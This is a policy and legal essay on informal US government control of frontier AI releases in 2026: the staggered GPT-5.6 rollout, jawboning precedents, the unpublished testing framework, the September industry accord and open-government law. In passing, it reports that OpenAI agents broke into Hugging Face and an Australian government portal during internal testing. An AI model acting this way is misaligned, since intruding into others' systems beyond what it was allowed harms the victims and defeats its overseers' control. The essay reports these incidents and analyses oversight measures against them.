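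Accounts differ on who controlled the list of customers with access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public post referred instead to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Read literally, the public post leaves OpenAI in charge of the list, but Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to OpenAI's own employees.

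In the same post, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from developers, network defenders and foreign partners. It said it was going along with the request because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

OpenAI also published its own evidence about the danger. On a test of hacking ability called ExploitBench, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview while producing a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety policy. A developer's tests of its own product need checking, but the White House offered no evidence to compare them with. It said only that it continued to work with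 AI companies on the challenges of scaling the technology (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

The restriction on Terra is the hardest to explain, because OpenAI described Terra as comparable to GPT-5.5, an earlier model it already sold. OpenAI also reported that all three versions had improved at hacking, which may have worried officials. If so, they could have said so in a sentence, and other developers would have known whether to expect the same request for their cheaper models.

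Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a green light after the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. It launched the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that there had been any green light, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

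### Officials choose the early users

Eight days after the launch, CNBC reported that officials had begun to decide more generally who could use new models early. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak, its own programme for network defenders. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases of this kind. The plan also included Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House had launched that week to work with private companies on finding and fixing software flaws. According to one source, it would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models.

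The White House again replied that it does not approve releases and that all testing and meetings are voluntary. No statute required approval, but the reply is hard to reconcile with officials' actions in June, when Lutnick sent Anthropic a list of the organisations that could use Mythos 5. CNBC's anonymous sources are weaker evidence about Gold Eagle because they were describing how it would work in future. By September, though, companies were competing to become "trusted partners" with early access, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

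The same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, Politico reported on 24 September. The institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that a British official confirmed the report, and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

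A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim is reasonable, since a model that can find flaws in American software becomes more dangerous as more people have access to it. But the institute's job is to find weaknesses in such models before their public release, so keeping it out removed a check on their safety. If this was a policy, the British government apparently had no published text to read or respond to.

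On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Outsiders had also learned of the request itself from newspapers. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

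### De facto licensing

Critics with differing politics describe these arrangements as licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls them "an emerging system of de facto licensing" that is voluntary in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute, as noted earlier, reached a similar view. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, describing a "backdoor licensing regime", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball describing an "informal" one without consistent rules. David Sacks, who had reportedly warned the President about de facto licensing in May, objected again after the GPT-5.6 request. He argued that restricting American models departed from the strategy of winning a global race through innovation, and that the country would do so "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

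The administration can point out that the President's order of 2 June expressly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes. The firm also notes that the procedures and standards for the voluntary process were still unpublished in July.

The choice of word has legal consequences. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence broadly, to include an agency's approval or any "other form of permission". Section 558 normally requires an agency to give the holder written notice and a chance to comply before it withdraws a licence, so a company that has one is partly protected against losing it suddenly. OpenAI had only assurances from officials, who denied having given it permission.

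### Three cases on jawboning

Officials have long asked companies to do things that the officials had no power to order, and courts have had to decide when such a request becomes an unlawful threat. The main cases all concern speech.

The earliest case, the US Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to ban books. The commission sent distributors notices that listed titles it considered "objectionable", thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to the police. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done, and the firm collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers.

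Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Court disagreed, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It also objected to the lack of legal safeguards. If the state had prosecuted Silverstein, a court would have had to decide whether each book was obscene. The commission got the books off the shelves without notice, a hearing, review by a judge or an explanation of what "objectionable" meant.

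Justice John Marshall Harlan replied in dissent that the publishers and distributors were substantial businesses, presumably with good lawyers, and could have ignored the notices or asked a court to rule on a particular book. That argument applies even more strongly to OpenAI. The majority did allow officials to consult a distributor privately if they are genuinely helping it to obey a valid law. That exception hardly covers the GPT-5.6 request, since no law set conditions for releasing the model that OpenAI needed help to meet.

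The US Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Vullo privately told executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in unrelated violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed. The Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group forcefully, but they may not use the state's power to make someone else punish it for its views. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute, and a threat need not be explicit.

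The justices endorsed four factors that lower courts had used as a rough guide, none of them decisive: the wording of the request, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The NRA won on the principle, but the appeals court in New York dismissed its suit in 2025, according to reports cited in Wikipedia's article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

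Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressing Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Lower courts had ordered officials to stop coercing the platforms. The Supreme Court threw out the order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and it did not decide whether anyone had been coerced. Standing, the right to bring a case, requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The platforms had started removing such posts before officials pressed them and had often used their own judgement afterwards, so the plaintiffs could not tie particular removals to particular officials well enough, or show that officials would probably cause more removals soon.

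Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought at least one user had shown enough. He warned that officials would learn from the two rulings together that a coercive campaign may succeed if it is sophisticated enough.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

The four questions from *Vullo* give mixed answers about GPT-5.6.

| Question | Signs of persuasion | Signs of coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Officials made a request, and OpenAI described its position as voluntary | Altman told staff that the government was approving each customer |
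| Power over the company | Neither White House office can license or fine an AI developer | Lutnick, who could send an export-control letter, spoke to Altman about the model that week |
| How the company took it | OpenAI was already showing officials the model and expected a staged release | OpenAI accepted much tighter limits than it had expected, and objected to them in public |
| Mention of consequences | Press accounts describe no explicit threat | The government had forced Anthropic's two newest models offline two weeks earlier |

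The last row matters most. OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose its best product within hours of a letter, so officials hardly needed to mention export controls. OpenAI also had less reason than Anthropic to hope a refusal would go unnoticed, because the person who sent that letter was asking about GPT-5.6 by name.

The government could answer that if one enforcement action turned every later request in the same industry into a threat, officials who had ever used their powers could never again ask that industry for anything. In *Vullo*, the regulator allegedly tied the demand to specific violations that Lloyd's had an interest in hiding. Nobody has reported such a link here, and OpenAI began cooperating before the letter to Anthropic. That early cooperation helps explain why OpenAI was willing to stage the release, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI let officials approve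 each customer, which it had not foreseen. Coercion is plausible but unproven on the public evidence, and a judge would want to know what Lutnick and the White House staff said to Altman.

A First Amendment claim would also require OpenAI to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. Rhode Island wanted to stop the sale of certain books, and the NRA accused Vullo of punishing its advocacy. Officials gave a security reason for delaying GPT-5.6, and nothing suggests that they objected to OpenAI's opinions or to what the model might express. NetChoice, a technology trade association, notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Vullo* to urge future litigants to consider carefully which First Amendment doctrine fits their facts. OpenAI could argue that its model is speech because software is speech. Courts have accepted this argument in part, but they let the government regulate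 what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. Courts would probably also let the government restrict a program that breaks into computers.

Jawboning in the everyday sense therefore includes pressure that does not violate the Constitution. A company pressured over something other than speech would have to argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers, and would face the problems with suing the White House described earlier. It could partly avoid them by suing the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the office's predecessor was an agency because it did more than advise the President. Even so, OpenAI would have had to persuade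 a court that a request to wait was a final decision with legal consequences.

### Why nobody sued

OpenAI had little to gain from a lawsuit. Anthropic needed 27 days to win an injunction against the supply-chain orders, about twice as long as the GPT-5.6 preview lasted. After 9 July, a court would probably have dismissed the case because there was nothing left to stop. OpenAI would also have had to contradict its public description of the arrangement as voluntary, while asking the same officials to treat its next model favorably.

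The Supreme Court noticed a version of this problem in *Bantam Books*. A distributor loses little by dropping a few titles, so Silverstein had no strong reason to sue. The publishers had a strong reason, because they could not recover what they had spent on a suppressed book, and the Court let them sue on that basis. GPT-5.6 had no equivalent of the publisher, because OpenAI both made and distributed the model. The others who lost out were customers, who each went two weeks without a better product.

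Those customers would have trouble showing standing after *Murthy*. A customer would have to prove that OpenAI would have sold it GPT-5.6 on 26 June if officials had not intervened. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was pairing stronger safeguards with a "phased release" because of its own uncertainty about the model. The government could quote that sentence to argue that OpenAI might have made the customer wait anyway. To get an order against future requests, the customer would also have to show that officials would probably hold back another model it was about to buy.

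An organisation that officials had struck off OpenAI's list would have a much better case, because the government's decision would have directly caused its loss. But it might never learn that it had been proposed, because OpenAI sent the names privately and published none of them. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June export controls, by contrast had a letter it could challenge.

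### The case for asking first

The request to OpenAI looks gentle compared with what happened to Anthropic. The letter took Fable 5 away from all its users for 18 days, while the request delayed GPT-5.6 for 13 days, during which about 20 organisations could use it. OpenAI also got something close to a hearing, with a month of demonstrations beforehand and technical staff available to answer CAISI's questions. Neither side had to pay for a legal fight over whether an export statute covers chatbots. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) describes a sensible purpose for the delay, which was to let intelligence agencies look for threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

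A request is also easy to drop. An agency may need months to repeal a rule, and officials who have defended an order in court may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The White House abandoned its position on British testers within three weeks of the first reports. That flexibility is valuable for a technology that changes every few months, and an official who had to wait for Congress in June would have had no way to delay the model.

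Most of these advantages went to the two parties in the conversation. The customers who had to wait had no chance to be heard. It is also unclear whether officials treated similar companies alike. The source who spoke to Axios hinted at a general rule, saying that this was what happened to models "of that caliber", but Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties and OpenAI received a request. On 26 June the government let roughly 100 companies and agencies use Mythos 5, a model with deliberately reduced safeguards, but only about 20 organisations use GPT-5.6. There may be good reasons for the differences, such as Anthropic's earlier vetting of its partners or OpenAI's greater willingness to cooperate. If cooperation was the reason, developers have learned that agreeing gets them gentler treatment, which makes later agreements harder to call voluntary.

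Developers outside these conversations faced no comparable delay. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Washington could not have prevented that by asking OpenAI to wait. For American developers, the administration decided in August to review only "closed" models, which developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A company that lets anyone download its model would escape the review, although nobody can recall such a model after its release. Small companies may also be at a disadvantage, since few can keep engineers in Washington for as long as officials have questions.

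Without a record, it is difficult to tell whether any of these differences is justified. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that AI companies were unsure which part of the government was in charge, because the White House had approached OpenAI while the Commerce Department had written to Anthropic. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, accepted that the government should be able to recall a dangerous model, but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Officials had been looking at GPT-5.6 for a month and had time to check a list of customers name by name, so urgency does not explain the lack of a record. They could have explained in a one-page notice who had made the request, what ability worried them, how they would choose customers and when the limits would end.

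## The voluntary testing framework and the White House accord

While officials were negotiating over individual models in the summer of 2026, the White House was trying to set up a regular procedure. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump about how they would check their own models. A developer that officials have briefed can now roughly predict what those officials will ask for, which OpenAI could not do in June. But neither the framework nor the accord imposes a legal duty, and officials have refused to publish the framework.

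### From the cancelled draft to the June order

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He called off the ceremony and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount. His supporters were divided. David Sacks, who had telephoned Trump that morning, wanted less oversight, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Days earlier, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

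The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm that compared the draft with the signed order. The signed order allows 30 days. The only other notable change BGR found was that the agencies must also consult the commerce secretary. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to the Vice President, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

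Officials disagree about what changed. According to FedScoop, Bessent told a Senate hearing the day after the signing that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up a cybersecurity clearinghouse, 30 days instead of 90. But the cancelled draft, which Gizmodo printed, already gave 30 days for the clearinghouse, so Bessent may have been thinking of an older version or of the period for testing models. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary". Executive orders do not go through notice and comment, so the public has learned only from leaks what the industry gained.

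The order, which the White House published in full, sets out a process with three steps:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can let officials use it for as long as 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.
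3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. A developer could therefore spend a month with officials and several more weeks with selected customers before selling the model to anyone else.

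Section 3(c) addresses fears of licensing by stating that section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Officials cannot cite section 3 as the source of such a power, but they can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline under export-control law, which did not contradict the order. Section 3(c) also does not cover requests that a company is afraid to refuse. In any case, a company could not sue over a breach of section 3(c), because the order creates no enforceable rights.

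### How many models would be under review at once

Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could handle all the models that might arrive during a 90-day review. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had pointed out that companies had once released six models in three months.

The average number of models under review equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the average length of a review (Little's law, a standard result in the study of queues). Six models in 90 days is one every 15 days. If each review takes 30 days, an average of 30 ÷ 15 = 2 models are under review at once. If each takes 90 days, the average is 90 ÷ 15 = 6.

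| Length of each review | Under review at once, if six models arrive every 90 days | Under review at once, if twelve arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in the industry wanted | About 1 | About 2 |
| 30 days, as in the signed order | 2 | 4 |
| 90 days, as in the cancelled draft | 6 | 12 |

These are averages. A testing centre would sometimes have more models to test, because rivals tend to release theirs close together, but it might also have fewer, because the framework covers only some models.

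The number of models submitted and the depth of the tests determine the testers' workload, while the length of the review window mainly determines how long developers wait. Suppose that a thorough review takes ten people 30 days and that two models are under review at any time. The centre then needs 20 testers. If officials spread the same work over 90 days, six models are under review at once, but each needs only a third as much work per day, so the centre still needs 20. At this pace, about six other models would come out during a 90-day review.

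CAISI would struggle with the workload at either length. If a tester costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, 20 testers would take half of its $10 million budget before it paid for any computing. Six models a quarter would also mean 24 reviews a year, compared with the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed in total by May 2026.

The order does not mention CAISI and only requires the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. According to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. Using the NSA, which has far more people and money, would ease the shortage of testers but move more of the process into an agency that publishes very little.

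### Seven unpublished pages

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits. On 3 August an official told reporters that the framework was complete. The next day the White House briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them it would not publish the text.

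The only reason officials are known to have given in August for withholding the text came from the official who announced that the framework was finished. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit seeking the text, reports that the official acknowledged the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the White House did not respond when Semafor asked for an explanation, and that officials planned a public event to promote the framework.

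Some of the framework's contents have become public anyway. Participants told Axios that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Officials were considering whether to add downloadable models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

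In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework had no procedure for companies to publicly report harm a model causes before its release. This is a serious gap, because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing. Axios also reported that companies were mostly relying on memory of what officials had shown them, so a company that remembers a deadline or confidentiality term differently from an official has nothing to check.

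Developers that missed the briefings know still less than Google, whose lawyers have at least read a draft. Semafor reported industry concern that these developers might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Smaller and open-source companies were generally absent from the discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), although a few smaller companies attended the August meeting. A start-up deciding when to launch a product cannot tell whether officials would consider it covered or how long they would need.

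In their 3 August letter about the June shutdown, the five Democratic senators also asked about the framework. They wanted to know the standards for restricting a model, which agencies and officials apply them, and whether outside experts could help design the benchmark. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated way around a model's safeguards from a dangerous capability, and treat developers with comparable models consistently. The senators offered to accept a classified annex and concluded that a predictable process would ultimately need a statute.

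Pressure also came from the right. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release the framework. They included the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but worried that a framework known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies.

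### What has to stay secret

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A serious benchmark of hacking ability might include unpatched software flaws or methods the NSA uses against foreign governments. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to do well or badly on them.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) grants this but distinguishes the test from the rules around it. For decades, export regulations have listed the encryption key lengths and computing speeds at which controls begin, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. De Mooy wants a similar public threshold for AI, so that developers can predict before they finish training a model whether officials will want to see it.

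Hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key. Training compute is easy to measure, and some laws rely on it, but De Mooy notes that developers can stay below a compute threshold by training more efficiently or by improving a model afterwards. A public threshold would have to be rough, and some developers might aim just below it. But the order already lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies best placed to game a threshold are likely to learn roughly where it is, while the public does not.

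Other parts of the process seem to have little to do with national security:

- **Who decides.** The order already names the NSA's director for covered models. It does not name the official who approves trusted partners.
- **Criteria for trusted partners.** A list of names might show attackers where to find an unreleased model, although Anthropic published eleven names itself in April. General criteria carry no such risk.
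- **Appeal.** A developer could take its objections to another official with the necessary clearance. Publishing that official's title would reveal nothing about a test.
- **Results.** De Mooy suggests yearly figures for the number of reviews, how long they took and how they ended.

De Mooy's proposal for expired reviews would be the hardest for officials to accept. If the review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their reasons. An official who found something alarming on day 29 might have no such power, since it is doubtful that existing law allows an agency to block a model's release within the United States. A dangerous model might then be released by default. But the official would face the same problem now if the developer stopped cooperating, because the framework is voluntary. Publishing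 a default would make the missing power obvious, and Congress could decide whether to grant it.

### The accord of 29 September

The accord deals with companies' internal controls rather than government testing. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Washington. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

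1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and ensures that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

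Banks and listed companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The design has a clear advantage over a general promise to be careful, because if the first team misses a model that has broken into another company's computers, the internal checkers or the auditor may catch it, and the directors cannot easily claim that nobody told them. But the reports go no further than the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell the public or the victim.

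The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considered it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

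The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced a timetable agreed with the companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for its board committee to have met to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

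Companies will hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could find that a company had followed them perfectly without finding that its models were safe. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators on their premises, so the December deadline may require little new from them.

A government task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force oversees this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon's memo calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and now helps supervise a safety agreement with the company. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how government should handle AI. If the count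 began that day, it ends in mid-February, after the companies' deadlines for setting their own minimum standards.

### The commitments of 2023

The accord had a predecessor in July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight pledges. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made promises both times.

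| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Inflection | Nvidia, xAI |
| Main promise | Test models inside and outside the company before release | Four layers of control during training and use |
| Outside check | Independent experts do part of the testing | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| What the public gets | Reports on each system's abilities and limits; marks on AI-generated content | No promised reports |
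| Dates | None | December 2026 and January 2027, added two months later |
| What was to follow | An executive order and legislation | Possibly laws or regulations, at some later time |

The accord is better suited than the 2023 pledges to the incidents of 2026. The pledges concentrate on testing before release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal during internal work. The accord covers training and names a board committee, which makes it easier to identify who failed.

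The 2023 pledges gave outsiders more to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but only insiders know whether a board committee has read an audit. Biden also presented the pledges as a step towards binding rules, and that October he signed the order that used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Like the pledges, the accord depends on one administration's attention and could fade under the next.

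### Regulation by deal

*Regulation by Deal* (2009), by the law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, examined this way of governing in the US government's response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, had no general power to take over a failing investment bank or insurer, so they negotiated instead. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped to finance JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns, an investment bank. In September it let another, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, and a day later it agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for nearly 80% of the company.

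Davidoff and Zaring described officials who behaved like dealmakers, using contracts to get results they could not easily order. Existing law limited the deals but left much room for improvisation. Officials could act quickly and tailor each deal to the company, but the outcomes were hard to reconcile. Bear Stearns and Lehman received very different treatment, and investors could not predict which example officials would follow next.

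The accord closely resembles the US government's 2008 agreement with nine large banks. On 13 October, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of the banks to a meeting and presented a one-page list of terms under which the government would buy shares in them. All nine had signed by that evening. Officials wanted every bank to take part so that investors would not single out the weak ones, and they made clear that the banks could not realistically refuse.

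The AI companies may have felt less pressure in September 2026. Amodei had already called for more oversight, and the terms required little of the companies. They also benefited because Trump presented self-policing as the answer to a series of alarming incidents, which makes new legislation less likely for a while. The accord treats its signers more equally than the June letter and request treated Anthropic and OpenAI, because all six accepted the same terms in a public document.

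The bank deals nevertheless had safeguards that the accord lacks. Ten days before Paulson's meeting, Congress had passed a law that authorised the share purchases and created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The Treasury's contracts with the banks were posted online and were enforceable. If an AI company never hires an auditor, the government cannot sue it for breaking the accord, though a regulator could perhaps treat a false public claim of compliance as deception.

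Courts were slow to review the 2008 deals and gave little to the people who lost out. AIG's largest shareholder sued over the government's stake, and in 2015 a trial judge found that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers but awarded no money. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, nine years after the rescue, ruling that it belonged to the company rather than the shareholder. Oversight by Congress and auditors was more useful because it started while the programme was still running.

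Informal AI oversight has at least one such connection to Congress. Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order called for, relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. When Protect Democracy sued, that protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. A senior official had admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The need for renewal gave Congress a reason to ask how the new and mostly secret programme worked.

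### Whether open-government laws apply

Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The Act covers agencies within the President's executive office but not the President's closest advisers, so Protect Democracy sent its request to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export bureau and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It asked for the framework, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the names of trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes, but not the classified benchmark.

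On 30 October the government refused to release any of the documents, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement about them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its index of 30 records totalling 60 pages. One, dated 31 July, is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal government deliberations.

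The claim that the framework contains classified information is surprising because an official reportedly called it unclassified in August. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, and perhaps only a few lines are sensitive. But the Act requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate, and the government maintains that it cannot separate any part of the 60 pages. Releasing a deadline or the name of an appeals official seems unlikely to endanger national security.

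The exemption for deliberations fits some of the records better than others. The index also lists a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, with discussion of legal authority. The exemption exists to protect drafts and legal advice, but it normally does not protect a policy that an agency has adopted and is applying. The government could argue that the framework is still changing, but an official had announced that it was finished. Officials had also shown it to companies with interests of their own. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that papers Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department were not internal, because the tribes were arguing for their own share of scarce water.

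A less familiar part of the Act, which may matter more, requires agencies to publish their general policies and procedures without waiting for a request. If an agency fails to publish one that it should have, it may not use it against a person who had no actual notice of its terms. Google and OpenAI have had such notice, but a start-up that officials never briefed could invoke this rule if they later held the framework against it. The Act's exemptions apply here too, so the start-up would first have to defeat the government's claims of secrecy.

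Responses under the Act are also slow. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for its refusal, and at the pace Chilson described, five or six new models would come out in that time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reported a record backlog of requests across the government and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. The Act also does not cover records that only a private company holds, such as an audit under the accord that goes only to Meta's board. If Meta gave the audit to the task force, the government could still withhold confidential business information.

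The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is meant to stop private parties from influencing officials behind closed doors. When the government sets up or uses a group with outside members to get collective advice, it normally has to announce the meetings, open them to the public, keep minutes and balance the members' points of view. A group of only federal employees is exempt. So are separate conversations, because the officials are then collecting individual opinions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each send edits to the framework without triggering the Act.

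The task force probably falls outside the Act as well. Environmental and open-government groups tried to use the Act against Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which had consulted industry executives in 2001. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them, holding that outsiders who attend meetings, even often, do not become members unless they have a vote or a veto. On that test, AI executives can meet Clayton's group as often as they like, provided the officials make the decisions. The Act also lets the director of national intelligence exempt, for national security reasons, a committee that the director's office sets up or uses.

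It is less clear whether the Act covers the companies' promise in the accord to meet regularly and agree on standards. The Act does not apply if the companies organise the meetings themselves, but it might if the task force convenes them and asks for a joint recommendation. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that two Democratic senators had written to the administration about industry influence on the framework. The Act would do little to expose such influence.

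The task force has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, including how to keep control of models and hold people accountable for them. This work should be easier to follow than the rest of what the task force does, because the council has outside members and has traditionally announced its meetings under the 1972 Act. The public may be able to hear the council discuss how to oversee frontier models before the seven pages on how officials already oversee them become public.

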